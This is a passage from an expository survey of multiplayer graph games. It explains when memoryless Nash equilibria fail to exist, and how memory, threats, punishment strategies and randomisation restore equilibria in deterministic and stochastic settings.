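A player who keeps making the same move therefore beats one who uses both moves infinitely often. No memoryless profile is an equilibrium:

- If neither player mixes, one of them loses, and would win by always making the other move.
- If only one player mixes, that player loses with probability 1, even if one of the moves is very unlikely each time. Always making the right one of the two moves would win.
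- If both players mix, all four vertices recur with probability 1 and both lose. Either could win by choosing one move and keeping to it.

In each case some player can raise their probability of winning from 0 to 1, so no memoryless profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

The objectives here depend only on which moves recur, not on their order or frequency. A player who tosses a coin makes both of her moves recur, so the coin toss does not protect her as it does in ordinary matching pennies.

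Player 1 wins if a, c and d recur, but loses if b also recurs or if only a and d recur. Her objective is therefore not in the 0–2 class of the Mostowski hierarchy, which sorts Muller objectives by the range of priorities they need. Both players' objectives are in the 1–3 class, in which every losing set has only losing subsets or only losing supersets. The 0–2 class is thus the largest in the hierarchy for which memoryless equilibria always exist.

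A game can lack a memoryless equilibrium even when only one player has a 1–3 objective. Suppose player 2 also wins when all four vertices recur. The game is then zero-sum, and his objective is in the 0–2 class. There is still no memoryless equilibrium, because if player 2 mixes, player 1 can win by keeping to one move.

The original game has an equilibrium without mixing if player 2 has one bit of memory. Player 2 remembers whether the token last passed through a or b, and moves to d after a and to c after b. If player 1 uses both her moves infinitely often, the play visits all four vertices infinitely often and she loses. If she eventually keeps to one move, player 2 wins. Always moving to a is a best response for her, and the two strategies form an equilibrium from every vertex.

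Alluwaym and colleagues omit the word "memoryless" from the printed theorem, which, taken literally, means that such games may have no equilibrium at all. But their argument considers only memoryless profiles, and they recall in their introduction that games with ω-regular objectives always have pure equilibria with finite memory.

### Endless play as an outcome

In *A Counterexample to Conjecture "Catch 22"*, Butyrin, Gurvich and colleagues (2024) recall an earlier game of almost the same shape. Two edges run in each direction between two vertices, and each of the four possible cycles is a separate outcome. Most research on such games instead treats all endless plays as one outcome. A deterministic graphical game is a turn-based game without chance in which each terminal vertex is one outcome, endless play is another, and every player ranks all the outcomes.

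Even two players may have no memoryless everywhere equilibrium in such a game. *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) describes two mechanics deciding whether to replace a machine. Each owns one vertex, and can either end the game there or pass the token to the other. If player 1 stops, they buy machine a₁, and if player 2 stops, they buy a₂. Both prefer a₁ to a₂. If neither ever stops, they buy nothing, which is the best outcome for player 1 and the worst for player 2.

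Suppose player 2 stops with some positive probability at every visit. The game then ends with probability 1 whatever player 1 does, so she should always stop and get a₁. But if she always stops, player 2 should never stop, because passing the token back gives him a₁ instead of a₂. If he never stops, she should never stop either, but then he would rather stop. So no memoryless profile is an equilibrium from both vertices.

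In the discounted quitting game, mixing breaks a similar circle of best replies, because payoffs there change gradually with the probabilities. Without discounting, the outcome can jump. If the mechanics pass the token with probabilities p₁ and p₂, at least one of which is below 1, play from player 1's vertex ends at

a₁ with probability (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₁p₂),

a₂ with probability p₁(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁p₂).

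These probabilities add up to 1, so endless play has probability 0. When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.99 or both 0.9999, each machine has a probability of about one half. But when p₁ = p₂ = 1, endless play has probability 1.

Because of this jump, the proofs of Nash's and Fink's theorems do not carry over. They use Kakutani's theorem, which requires every limit of best replies to be a best reply to the limit. This fails here because stopping is player 1's best reply for every p₂ below 1, but not for p₂ = 1.

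Each starting vertex, taken separately, has a positional equilibrium. From player 1's vertex, both players plan to stop. From player 2's vertex, player 2 stops and player 1 plans to pass.

The game also has a memoryless profile that is an ε-equilibrium from both vertices. Player 1 always stops, and player 2 stops with a small probability η at every visit. Player 1 replies optimally because she cannot make play endless. Player 2 would gain only η times the difference between his payoffs for a₁ and a₂ by never stopping.

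### Drawing a move once or at every visit

Above, players mix by drawing a new move at every visit to a vertex, which Gurvich and Naumova call the Markov realisation. They compare it with an a priori realisation, in which a player draws one move for each vertex before play starts and repeats it at every visit. An a priori strategy randomises only its initial memory state, so it is not memoryless.

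If the players in the mechanics' game draw their moves in advance with p₁ = p₂ = 0.99, both draw "pass" with probability p₁p₂, or about 0.98. In that case the token circles forever. The outcome probabilities now change continuously with p₁ and p₂. If each player owns one vertex and the start is fixed, the game reduces to a finite payoff table, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which each player draws a move in advance. But the mechanics' game still has no such equilibrium that works from both vertices.

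When players choose afresh at every visit, the size of the payoffs can decide whether mixing helps. Gurvich and Naumova study three players in a ring, each of whom either stops the game or passes the token to the next player. A player receives 4 if the next player stops, u if she stops herself, 1 if the previous player stops and 0 if nobody does, where u is between 1 and 4. There is no positional everywhere equilibrium. For u = 3, there is a mixed one in which everyone passes with probability ½. A player who passes then expects

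½ · 4 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 3,

which is what she gets by stopping.

For u = 2, no memoryless everywhere equilibrium exists. If all three players pass with the same probability p, they are indifferent only if

2 = 4(1 − p) + p(1 − p) + 2p².

The solutions are p = 1 and p = 2, but 2 is not a probability. When p = 1, nobody ever stops, so everyone receives 0 and would gain by stopping. For general payoffs, Gurvich and Naumova compute a ratio for each player. The numerator is how much better it is for her if the next player stops than if she does, and the denominator is how much worse it is if the previous player stops. A memoryless everywhere equilibrium exists exactly when the product of the three ratios is less than 1. In this example, the condition is u > 2.5.

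### Three players and a fixed start

Two players always have a positional equilibrium from a fixed start, but three may have no memoryless equilibrium at all. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with seven vertices. Player 1 starts at s and moves to v or z. Player 2 moves from v to w or the terminal a₁, and from w to z or the terminal a₂. Player 3 moves from z to w or the terminal a₃. Play is endless only if the token moves back and forth between w and z forever. With the following payoffs, the game has no memoryless equilibrium.

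| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Endless play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Player 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Players 1 and 3 each have two positional strategies and player 2 has four, so there are 16 positional profiles. The next table gives the outcome of each profile and lists in brackets the players who could gain by deviating.

| Players 1 and 3 | Player 2: v to w, w to z | v to w, w to a₂ | v to a₁, w to z | v to a₁, w to a₂ |
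|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to v, z to w | endless (2) | a₂ (2) | a₁ (1) | a₁ (1) |
| s to v, z to a₃ | a₃ (3) | a₂ (2) | a₁ (2) | a₁ (2) |
| s to z, z to w | endless (2) | a₂ (3) | endless (2) | a₂ (3) |
| s to z, z to a₃ | a₃ (3) | a₃ (1) | a₃ (1, 3) | a₃ (1) |

Mixing at every visit does not produce an equilibrium either. The proof depends on what players 2 and 3 do when the token is at w or z, and it uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes.

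Suppose first that player 3 sometimes moves to a₃. Player 2 can then guarantee a₃, his favourite outcome, by always moving from v to w and from w to z, so in any equilibrium the outcome must be a₃ with probability 1. If player 2 always moves from w to z, player 3 can do better by always returning to w, so that play never ends. If player 2 sometimes moves from w to a₂, the token must never reach w, so player 1 must always move to z. But a₃ is player 1's worst outcome, and moving to v would give her some chance of a₁ or a₂.

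Now suppose that player 3 always returns to w, and player 2 sometimes moves from w to a₂. Any play that reaches w or z then ends at a₂. Player 1 prefers a₂ to a₁ and can guarantee it by moving to z, so in an equilibrium the outcome must be a₂ with probability 1. If the token sometimes goes through v, player 2 would rather move from v to a₁. If it always goes straight to z, player 3 would rather move to a₃.

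The only other possibility is that both players keep moving the token between w and z forever once it arrives. Player 1 prefers this to a₁, so in an equilibrium she makes sure it happens. But endless play is player 2's worst outcome, so he would rather move to a₂.

As with the mechanics, a small probability of stopping gives an ε-equilibrium. Player 1 moves to v, player 2 moves from v to w, and player 3 moves from z to a₃. At w, player 2 moves to z with probability 1 − η and to a₂ with probability η. Player 3 no longer gains by returning to w, because if she always did so, play would end at a₂, her worst outcome. Player 1 also has no better move. Only player 2 could gain, by always moving from w to z, and with the payoffs in the table he would gain 9η.

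For these payoffs, Boros and colleagues also prove that there is no equilibrium when the players draw their moves in advance, if player 2 makes separate draws for v and w. The payoffs no longer jump as the probabilities change, but player 2 may need to coordinate his two moves. If he instead draws a whole positional strategy at once, Nash's theorem applies to the table of 16 profiles, so an equilibrium exists. In one equilibrium, player 1 moves to v with probability 1/3 and player 3 returns to w with probability 1/12. Player 2 never ends the game himself with probability 2/29, and otherwise plans to end it at whichever of his vertices the token reaches first. Both plans give him about 9.17. Separate draws would sometimes combine moving from v to w with moving from w to a₂, which gives him only 6.5.

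Even this profile is stable only against other positional strategies. If player 2 can remember where the token came from, he can raise his payoff to 9.25 by moving from w to z when the token arrives from v, and to a₂ when it arrives from z.

### Conditions that guarantee a positional equilibrium

For two players, the proof uses the same kind of test as for simultaneous moves at a single vertex. Whichever outcomes we count as wins for player 1, with the rest as wins for player 2, one of the players has a positional strategy that guarantees a win. The table with player 1's positional strategies as rows and player 2's as columns is therefore determined. Gurvich proved in 1975 that every determined two-player table has a pure equilibrium, however the players rank the outcomes.

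The argument does not extend to three players. In every deterministic graphical game, a similar table is determined whichever group of players acts as one player, with the rest acting as the other. The three-player game above also has this property but has no equilibrium.

The short proof for games in which each player owns only one vertex relied on the assumption that everyone ranks endless play last. Boros and colleagues proved in 2025 that these games have a positional equilibrium whatever the rankings. We can assume that each vertex has at most one edge to a terminal, the best one available to its owner, and at least one edge elsewhere. If the token can reach a cycle without visiting any vertex whose owner would rather move to a terminal than play forever, the players can follow that cycle while everyone else also avoids the terminals. Otherwise, we delete just enough edges belonging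 to players who would rather stop to leave no cycles in the relevant part of the arena, then work backwards from the terminals. If one of these players used a deleted edge, play would be endless, which that player ranks below stopping.

The three-player counterexample narrowly fails the conditions of this theorem and of the one for games with at most three terminals, which an attempt in 2009 had failed to prove. It fails the first theorem's conditions only because player 2 has a second vertex. It has three terminals, as the second theorem allows, but that theorem also requires players to rank endless play last, and players 1 and 3 do not.

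Another sufficient condition is that the players can reverse every move that does not lead to a terminal. Gurvich conjectured this in 2021, and Boros, Franciosa, Gurvich and Vyalyi proved it in 2024.

Researchers do not know whether a positional equilibrium always exists when everyone ranks endless play last and there are more than three terminals. In 2016, Boros and colleagues conjectured that a counterexample exists, though it may be much larger than their three-player game. In 2025, Boros and Gurvich, with Makino, conjectured that no counterexample exists.

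A counterexample would imply that there is a game whose only positional equilibria give the outcome every player likes least. In some games, play can cycle forever in equilibrium, even though everyone ranks this outcome last, because no player can reach a terminal by deviating alone. If we replace the terminals of such a game with the start of the counterexample, the cyclic equilibrium survives. No positional equilibrium of the new game can end at a terminal, because it would contain a positional equilibrium of the counterexample, which has none.

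Gurvich (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person deterministic graphical games; Catch 22*, proposed a stronger conjecture, called "Catch 22", that in every game without a positional equilibrium, at least two players prefer endless play to at least two terminals. This was true of every such game that computer searches had found. In the three-player game, these are players 1 and 3.

Butyrin and colleagues disproved a version of the conjecture in which infinite plays can have different outcomes, depending on which part of the arena the token ends up in. Their game has three players, two terminals and three cyclic outcomes, and none of its 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 positional profiles is an equilibrium. Player 2 ranks both terminals below some cyclic outcome, while each of the other two players ranks just one terminal below some cyclic outcome. The game does have an equilibrium when the three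 cyclic outcomes are treated as one, so it does not refute the original conjecture, which remains open.

### Two safety players and chance

Chance vertices can turn the payoffs of the three-player game into probabilities of winning. Hansen and Raskin point out that the game's rankings allow endless play to be the best outcome for players 1 and 3 and the worst for player 2. After the conversion, players 1 and 3 have safety objectives and player 2 has a reachability objective. The theorem for deterministic games with these objectives therefore does not extend to games with chance vertices.

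Hansen and Raskin's own counterexample has only two players, both with safety objectives. Secchi and Sudderth had proved that games with safety objectives always have an equilibrium, and asked whether there is always a memoryless one. The counterexample shows that there is not. The players take turns to continue or try to quit, starting with Player 1.

| Move | Both win | Both lose | The other player moves next |
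|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 quits | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Player 1 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 quits | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Player 2 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each time player 2 continues, he also risks losing, because the token passes with probability ¼ through a vertex that is unsafe for him but safe for player 1. If he loses this way, play goes on, and player 1 can still win or lose. If play never ends, player 1 wins.

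A memoryless profile consists of two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, with which the players try to quit. Player 1's best reply depends only on whether player 2 ever quits:

- If p₂ = 0, she wins for certain by never quitting. If she quits with any positive probability, one of her attempts eventually ends the game, and she wins with probability only 2/3.
- If p₂ > 0, the game ends with probability 1 whatever she does. She wins with probability 2/3 if her attempt ends it and 1/3 if his does, so she should always quit.

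To find player 2's best reply, let u be his probability of winning when it is player 1's turn and he has not yet lost. Quitting is worth ¼ + u/4 to him and continuing is worth 3u/4, so he should continue if u is above ½ and quit if it is below. To make him indifferent, u must be ½, and his probability of winning at his own turn is then 3/8. Player 1's turn gives

½ = ½p₁ + (1 − ¾p₁) · 3/8,

so p₁ = 4/7. He should always continue if p₁ is larger than this and always quit if it is smaller.

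No pair of probabilities is stable. If p₂ = 0, player 1 never quits, and player 2 should then always quit. If p₂ > 0, player 1 always quits, and player 2 should then always continue. Player 2 is indifferent when p₁ = 4/7, but no value of p₂ makes player 1 willing to mix.

The cause is again a jump. When at least one of p₁ and p₂ is positive, player 1 wins with probability

(8p₁ + 4p₂ − 3p₁p₂)/(12p₁ + 12p₂ − 9p₁p₂).

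This is never above 2/3, even when both probabilities are tiny, but when both are 0 she wins for certain.

In this game, we can answer the question by considering two probabilities. In general, deciding whether a turn-based stochastic game has a memoryless equilibrium within given payoff bounds is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, as Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) recall in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*.

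The game does have memoryless ε-equilibria. Let player 1 always quit and player 2 quit with a small probability η. Player 1's strategy is a best response, because play cannot go on forever. Player 2 would do best never to quit, but this would raise his probability of winning from the start of the game by less than 0.02η.

### One bit of memory

Secchi and Sudderth's equilibria use one shared bit per player to record who has already lost. In Hansen and Raskin's game, remembering whether player 2 has lost is enough. Once he has, his moves no longer affect his own payoff, so he can play in a way that changes player 1's incentives earlier in the game.

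In one equilibrium, neither player quits after player 2 has lost, so player 1 wins for certain from then on. Before that, player 1 quits with probability 4/7, which keeps player 2 indifferent as before. To find p₂, suppose player 1 wins with probability r at her own turn and t at player 2's turn, while he has not yet lost. Quitting is worth ½ + t/4 to her and continuing is worth t, so she is indifferent when t = 2/3, and then r is also 2/3. At player 2's turn, the token returns to her without his having lost with probability ¾ − p₂/2. She also has a probability of ¼ of winning at once or reaching the stage at which she is certain to win. This gives

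2/3 = (¾ − p₂/2) · 2/3 + ¼,

so p₂ = ¼. Player 1 wins with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability ½.

The same bit also makes an equilibrium possible without mixing. Player 1 always quits, while player 2 always continues until he loses and always quits afterwards. Player 1 no longer benefits from waiting for him to lose, because he will then try to end the game himself, and his attempts are worse for her than her own. She wins with probability 43/65 (about 0.66) and he wins with probability 8/13 (about 0.62). Compared with the mixed equilibrium, player 2 does better and player 1 slightly worse.

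Both profiles are subgame-perfect. After player 2 has lost, every move is equally good for him, so his threat to change his behaviour is credible.

### Reachability players and chance

Games with reachability objectives can also lack a memoryless equilibrium. Adding a chance vertex to the ring of three players, which picks each of the three vertices as the start with positive probability, gives an example. A memoryless profile is then an equilibrium only if it is an equilibrium from all three vertices, because each player has a best reply that is optimal from every vertex. With u = 2, the game therefore has no memoryless equilibrium. Dividing all the payoffs by 4 and replacing each terminal with a suitable lottery over the players' targets turns it into a turn-based reachability game. Hansen and Raskin leave open whether two players are enough for such an example.

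When players can move simultaneously, even a game without chance moves can lack a memoryless ε-equilibrium. Hansen and Raskin start from the three-player game of Flesch and colleagues and replace its terminals with small one-round games in which every player wins or loses. Each small game has only one possible equilibrium payoff for each player, chosen to match the original terminal after rescaling. The resulting deterministic concurrent reachability game, like the original, has no memoryless ε-equilibrium for small ε. They found no such example for safety objectives, and they leave open whether a memoryless ε-equilibrium always exists for those objectives, even with two players who take turns.

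## Using memory and threats to hold an equilibrium together

Players who remember the past can react to a deviation. In the six-player circle, always passing the token forwards failed because b could win by returning it to a. Suppose instead that the player at the start passes the token forwards, and everyone who receives it from one neighbour passes it to the other. If b returns the token to a, then a passes it to f, and it leaves b's neighbourhood. If b sends it to c, then c passes it to d, with the same result. So b, d and f lose whatever they do, while a, c and e win from every start. With one bit of memory each, the players have a pure everywhere equilibrium in a game where memoryless players have to mix.

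In this game, one simple rule defeats every deviator. In most games, the right reaction depends on who deviated.

### Agreed paths and punishments

The standard construction applies to turn-based games without chance. Player i's guarantee at a vertex is the value, from that vertex, of the zero-sum game in which all the other players unite against i. The players agree on a path. As soon as some player i leaves it, the others switch permanently to a joint strategy that holds i to this guarantee.

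The plan is a Nash equilibrium if, at each vertex on the path, the player who moves there gets at least her guarantee by staying on the path. Deviating cannot give her more, because none of her moves leads to a vertex where her guarantee is higher.

Such a path results when every player uses her own optimal strategy against the others. For parity and mean payoff, each player has a positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex. The path follows this strategy from each vertex it visits, so it gives her at least the payoff she can guarantee from there.

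The three-player game with seven vertices, which has no memoryless equilibrium, has a pure equilibrium of this type. Player 1 moves from s to v, and player 2 ends the game at a₁, where the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 9 and 11. If player 1 moves to z instead, player 3 moves to a₃, where player 1 gets 0. If player 2 moves from v to w instead, player 3 always returns the token from z to w, so player 2 gets at most 1. Player 3 needs one bit of memory to record whether the token came to z from s or from w.

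For reachability, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, Main proves that a path is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when it never visits a vertex from which a player who loses on the path could have forced a win. If it did, that player could follow the path to this vertex and then switch to a winning strategy. For a safety objective, only the vertices up to the first unsafe one matter, because after that the player has already lost.

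This condition reduces finding an equilibrium with particular winners to finding a path. According to Main, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, but takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives.

The same idea works for all Borel objectives. By a theorem of Martin, after every history either a given player can force a win or the others can together prevent it. Each player follows a winning strategy as soon as she has one. If she loses, she never had one, so the others could have stopped her from winning after any deviation. *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games* describes such threats as the main idea behind the theorem that every multiplayer game with Borel objectives has a Nash equilibrium. The strategies are pure, but they may need unlimited memory.

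When players move simultaneously, they may need randomised strategies to punish a deviator. Avni and Murra (2026), in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, found an exception in games where players with whole-number budgets bid for the right to move the token and the highest bidder pays the others. If each vertex has a fixed order of players for breaking ties and another for distributing leftover coins, then for any two opposing coalitions, one has a pure winning strategy. Pure strategies are therefore enough to punish deviators, and every such game with win-or-lose objectives has a pure Nash equilibrium. Under other tie-breaking rules, there may be no pure winning strategy for either coalition, even in a game with four players who have one coin each.

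### A threat that has to wait

A game can have memoryless equilibria, but none with the payoffs the players want. Suppose play starts at w, where player 2 can move to u or end the game with payoffs (0, 0). At u, player 1 can end the game with payoffs (1, 1) or return to w. If neither player ends the game, the payoffs are (2, 0).

For the payoffs to be (1, 1), the game must end at u with probability 1, since every other outcome gives player 2 nothing. A memoryless player 2 must then always move to u, because otherwise the game could end at w on the first visit. But if player 2 always moves to u, player 1 does better by returning the token forever and receiving 2. So no memoryless equilibrium gives (1, 1), even if the players randomise. There are only two memoryless equilibria from w. In both, player 1 always returns the token and player 2 gets 0, but player 2 ends the game at once in one and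 never ends it in the other.

With one bit of memory, player 2 can choose to punish player 1 only if she returns to w. He moves to u on the first visit to w and ends the game on any later visit. Player 1 now ends the game at u, because returning to w would give her 0 instead of 1. Player 2 also receives 1, the most he can get, so this is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1).

Stopping with a small probability η at every visit gives only an ε-equilibrium, as in the mechanics' game, and here each player's payoff is 1 − η. With memory, player 2 can make the threat without risking an early end to the game.

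### Remembering the path and the deviator

Suppose the agreed path has L steps before it starts to repeat, and the players have positional punishing strategies. They need L memory states to keep their place on the path and one more for each of the n possible deviators, or L + n in total. If the path comes from positional strategies, the current vertex determines the next move, so n + 1 states are enough. With only two players, each needs only one bit to record whether the other has deviated.

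Main gives a four-player reachability game in which the players need memory both to follow the path and to punish. For players 1 and 2 to win, the token has to travel from a vertex v₀ through v₁ and v₂ to player 1's target, then back to v₀ and on to player 2's target. Players 3 and 4 own v₁ and v₂, and either can divert the token to a vertex where player 1 must choose between player 3's target and player 4's. If she remembers who diverted it, she can punish that player by choosing the other's target. Otherwise, at least one of them gains by diverting it, even if she chooses at random.

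The number L can grow with the arena, but the bounds already given for reachability and safety do not. The table compares those bounds with Main's bounds for other objectives, when all n players have the same type of objective. Main published this work in 2024 and extended it in 2026.

| Objective | Memory states per player, finite arena with m vertices | Infinite arena |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | n² | n² |
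| Safety | n² + 2n | n² + 2n |
| Reaching a target at the lowest cost | n² + 2n | n² + 2n |
| Büchi | m + n² + n | finite |
| Co-Büchi | m + 2n | finite |

For reachability, the proof cuts an equilibrium path at the first visit to each winner's target and removes detours, so that no vertex occurs twice between cuts. This leaves at most n stretches, and within each one the current vertex determines the next move. The players need to remember only which stretch they are on and which player to punish if the token leaves it, which gives at most n² combinations.

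The players also save memory by ignoring harmless deviations. If a losing player moves the token off the current stretch, the others play a positional strategy against her, but if the token comes back, they continue along the path. She still cannot win, because her target lies inside the region from which she can force a win, and the token never enters that region. The path lies entirely outside it, she cannot enter it by her own moves, and the others' strategy keeps the token out when it is off the path.

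When players want to reach their targets quickly, even a player who reaches her target in equilibrium may gain by deviating to reach it sooner. The others may then have to keep punishing her after the token returns to the equilibrium path, which requires extra memory states.

With Büchi objectives, ignoring deviations can let a losing player win. Her target may lie on an early part of the path, and she could bring the token back there again and again. Main describes a family of two-player Büchi games where the memory needed for an equilibrium in which player 2 wins grows in proportion to the number of vertices.

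### From two players to many

Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, give general conditions under which finite-memory strategies for two-player games yield a finite-memory equilibrium for many players. They use threshold games, in which one player tries to achieve something better than a given play while all the others try to prevent it. The conditions apply to each player separately, so different players may have different kinds of preferences:

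- After every history, one side can win each threshold game, and each side needs only a fixed finite list of finite-memory strategies to win whenever it can.
- A finite automaton can read the history and decide whether a given strategy on the list is optimal from that point.
- If inserting one more detour into a play always improves it for a player, then taking detours forever is better for her than the original play.

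If each list contains k strategies of T bits and each automaton uses D bits, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which each of the n players uses at most

n(kD + kT + log k) + 1

bits of memory. The last bit records whether anyone has deviated. While following the path, each player simulates the others' strategies to know what they should do. After a deviation, she can reuse this memory for the punishment.

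Without the third condition, there may be no equilibrium. In an example from Le Roux and Pauly, the token goes round a cycle c₁, b₁, c₂, b₂. Player 1 owns c₁ and c₂, player 2 owns b₁ and b₂, and the owner of the current vertex can end the game instead of passing the token on. If someone ends the game, each player receives the number of visits so far to the other player's vertices. If the game never ends, both receive −1.

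The threshold games are easy to solve. At c₁, player 1 can guarantee at most one more visit to player 2's vertices, which she gets by moving to b₁ now and ending the game if the token reaches c₂. This strategy is positional, and the other vertices are similar. But the game has no pure equilibrium. If a player ends it, that player could gain at least 1 by waiting another turn. If nobody ends it, both players get their worst outcome, so either would do better by ending it.

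The second condition can fail when a player wants to keep the lowest energy level she ever reaches as high as possible. Her best move may depend on whether the current level is the lowest so far, which a finite automaton cannot track if the energy has no upper limit. The theorem does apply if the energy is stored in a battery with fixed capacity that loses any excess, even when the player also cares about priorities.

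A single player whose objective combines mean payoff with parity may need infinite memory to reach her best payoff, as an earlier example showed. In such cases, Le Roux and Pauly treat payoffs that differ by less than ε as equal, and prove that multiplayer mean-payoff parity games have finite-memory ε-equilibria.

Two players often need no threats. *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2018) generalises Gurvich's theorem on determined two-player tables. Suppose a two-player game has finitely many outcomes and, however we divide them into wins and losses, one of the players has a positional winning strategy. Then the game has a positional equilibrium however each player ranks the outcomes. For example, suppose two players care only about the largest priority that occurs infinitely often, and each has their own ranking of the priorities. Any division into winning and losing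 priorities gives a parity game after renumbering, so the players have a positional equilibrium from each start. A third player can make memory necessary, as in the three-player game above, where player 3 has to react differently at z depending on who deviated.

### Threats that players would carry out

In the game with w and u, player 2's threat is not yet credible. Once the token has returned to w, ending the game gives him 0, but moving to u would give him 1 if player 1 still planned to end the game there.

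The players can solve this problem by also planning for what happens if player 2 fails to punish. If player 2 moves to u on his second visit to w, player 1 returns the token from then on, and player 2 keeps moving to u. He now gets 0 whether he punishes or not, so he is willing to punish. Player 1 is willing to return the token forever because endless play gives her 2. The plan is subgame-perfect and still gives (1, 1). Player 2 needs three memory states, for his first, second and later visits to w. Indifference also made the threat credible in the stay-in-a-set game, where a player who had already lost could change his behaviour without lowering his payoff.

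Ummels proved in *Rational Behavior and Strategy Construction in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (2006, cited by Alluwaym and colleagues) that turn-based win-or-lose games with ω-regular objectives always have a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium with finite memory, in which all threats are credible. In 2008, Grädel and Ummels extended the existence result to Borel objectives, but without guaranteeing finite memory.

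Subgame-perfect equilibria also exist when players want to reach their targets as early as possible. *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) proves this by stopping the game after N steps and solving it by backward induction. As N grows, some choice after each history recurs in infinitely many of these solutions, and König's lemma lets such choices be combined into one strategy profile. A player who gained by deviating from this profile would reach her target after finitely many steps, so the same deviation would be profitable in a sufficiently long finite game, which is impossible.

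With more than two levels of outcome, credible threats may not exist. For example, the game of the two mechanics has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the players have unlimited memory. Both mechanics prefer a₁, the result if player 1 stops, to a₂, the result if player 2 stops. Endless play is the best outcome for player 1 and the worst for player 2.

To see why, suppose player 2 plans to stop at some visit. Player 1 would then stop just before it, because she prefers a₁ to a₂. Player 2 would therefore pass the token at all his earlier visits and wait for a₁. So he can plan to stop at no more than one visit. After that visit, or from the beginning if there is none, he never stops. Player 1 then never stops either, since endless play is her favourite outcome. But in that case player 2 would do better by stopping.

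With suitable rewards on its edges, this game becomes a mean-payoff game. Brice notes that subgame-perfect equilibria need not exist in such games. Brice's thesis analyses these equilibria using a "negotiation function". The analysis starts with the payoff that the owner of each vertex can guarantee against completely hostile opponents. The function then recalculates this payoff, allowing opponents only threats that respect everyone's current guarantees. Once recalculating changes nothing, the plays that meet the guarantees at every vertex are the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria. Brice uses this method to prove that deciding whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists within given payoff bounds is NP-complete for co-Büchi, parity and mean-payoff games.

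### When the agreed play is random

All these threats depend on noticing a deviation. If the players use pure strategies, a single wrong move reveals it. This is also true when the arena has chance vertices, because everyone can see whether a player or chance made the move. Players can therefore use threats in turn-based stochastic games with ω-regular objectives, and Alluwaym and colleagues recall that these games always have pure Nash equilibria.

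A deviation from a randomised choice is much harder to detect. Suppose the plan tells player 1 to toss a fair coin between a and b at every visit to v, but she would rather choose a. The plan allows both moves, so when the others see her choose a, they cannot tell whether she tossed the coin, and if she visits v only once, they never find out.

If v recurs, the others can look for suspicious patterns. They might punish her after ten choices of a in a row, but an honest player also produces such a run eventually, with probability 1. To avoid this, they can divide the visits into blocks of length 10, 11, 12 and so on, and punish her only if she chooses a throughout a block. The chance that they ever punish an honest player is then at most

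2^(−10) + 2^(−11) + 2^(−12) + … = 2^(−9),

or about 0.002. This test catches a player who always chooses a, but it has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of ever catching one who chooses a with probability 0.6. Comparing the frequencies of a and b over longer and longer blocks would reveal any fixed bias, but the players would have to count without limit.

Players with finite memory cannot keep testing for deviations forever, under threat of permanent punishment, without eventually punishing an honest player. As long as some sequence of moves would trigger the punishment, a fair coin has at least a fixed positive chance of producing such a sequence within a fixed number of moves. So, with probability 1, the other players either punish an honest player or reach a memory state from which they will never punish anyone. In the second case, player 1 can choose a from then on without being punished.

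Mixed equilibria therefore often rely on something other than threats, such as indifference in the quitting game or, in the six-player circle, coin tosses that make every deviation unprofitable. If only long-run frequencies matter, the players can replace the coin with a fixed schedule, such as alternating between a and b. The other players then see any departure from the schedule at once, so threats work again.

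## Equilibrium goals that no deterministic strategy meets, whatever its memory

A deterministic strategy, whatever its memory, cannot replace a random choice that a player makes only once. Suppose player 1 makes a single choice between two terminal vertices with payoffs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and players 2 and 3 never move. Player 1 gets 1 either way, so all her strategies are equilibria. If she chooses the first terminal with probability p, the expected payoffs of players 2 and 3 are p and 1 − p. An equilibrium that gives both of them at least ½ in expectation therefore requires p = ½.

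Memory cannot help her, because the history contains only the starting vertex when she chooses. She needs the coin because the goal is an average of two outcomes, and a pure strategy produces only one of them. Unlike the players in matching pennies, she does not need to hide her choice. In any deterministic arena, a pure profile produces a single play, so if all the objectives are win-or-lose, every player's payoff is 0 or 1. Any goal that puts some player's payoff strictly between 0 and 1 therefore requires randomisation.

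### Sharing without a coin

Player 1 can sometimes split the payoffs evenly without randomising if she chooses repeatedly. Suppose she owns a vertex with two loops, and the same two payoff vectors are now rewards on the loops. If each player's payoff is the mean of their rewards, she can alternate between the loops so that players 2 and 3 each get ½.

With discounting, the first reward has weight 1, and all the later ones together have weight λ/(1 − λ). For λ = ½ these are equal, so player 1 can equalise the shares by giving player 2 the first reward and player 3 all the others. For λ below ½, whoever gets the first reward gets more than half of the total, so player 1 can only make the expected shares equal by randomising. For λ above ½, player 1 can always equalise the shares by giving player 2 each reward that still fits into half of the total and giving player 3 the rest. This schedule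 may never repeat, in which case player 1 needs unlimited memory.

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence made up of two given rewards has exactly a given discounted sum. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always do this. Brice proves that deciding whether a discounted game has a Nash equilibrium within given payoff bounds is at least as hard.

Chance vertices can also supply the randomness. If a fair chance move sends the token to one of two vertices before it reaches player 1's single choice, she can use one bit of memory to base her choice on which vertex it was, and she doesn't need to randomise. If the chance move has probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, her pure strategies can give player 2 only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so she has to randomise again.

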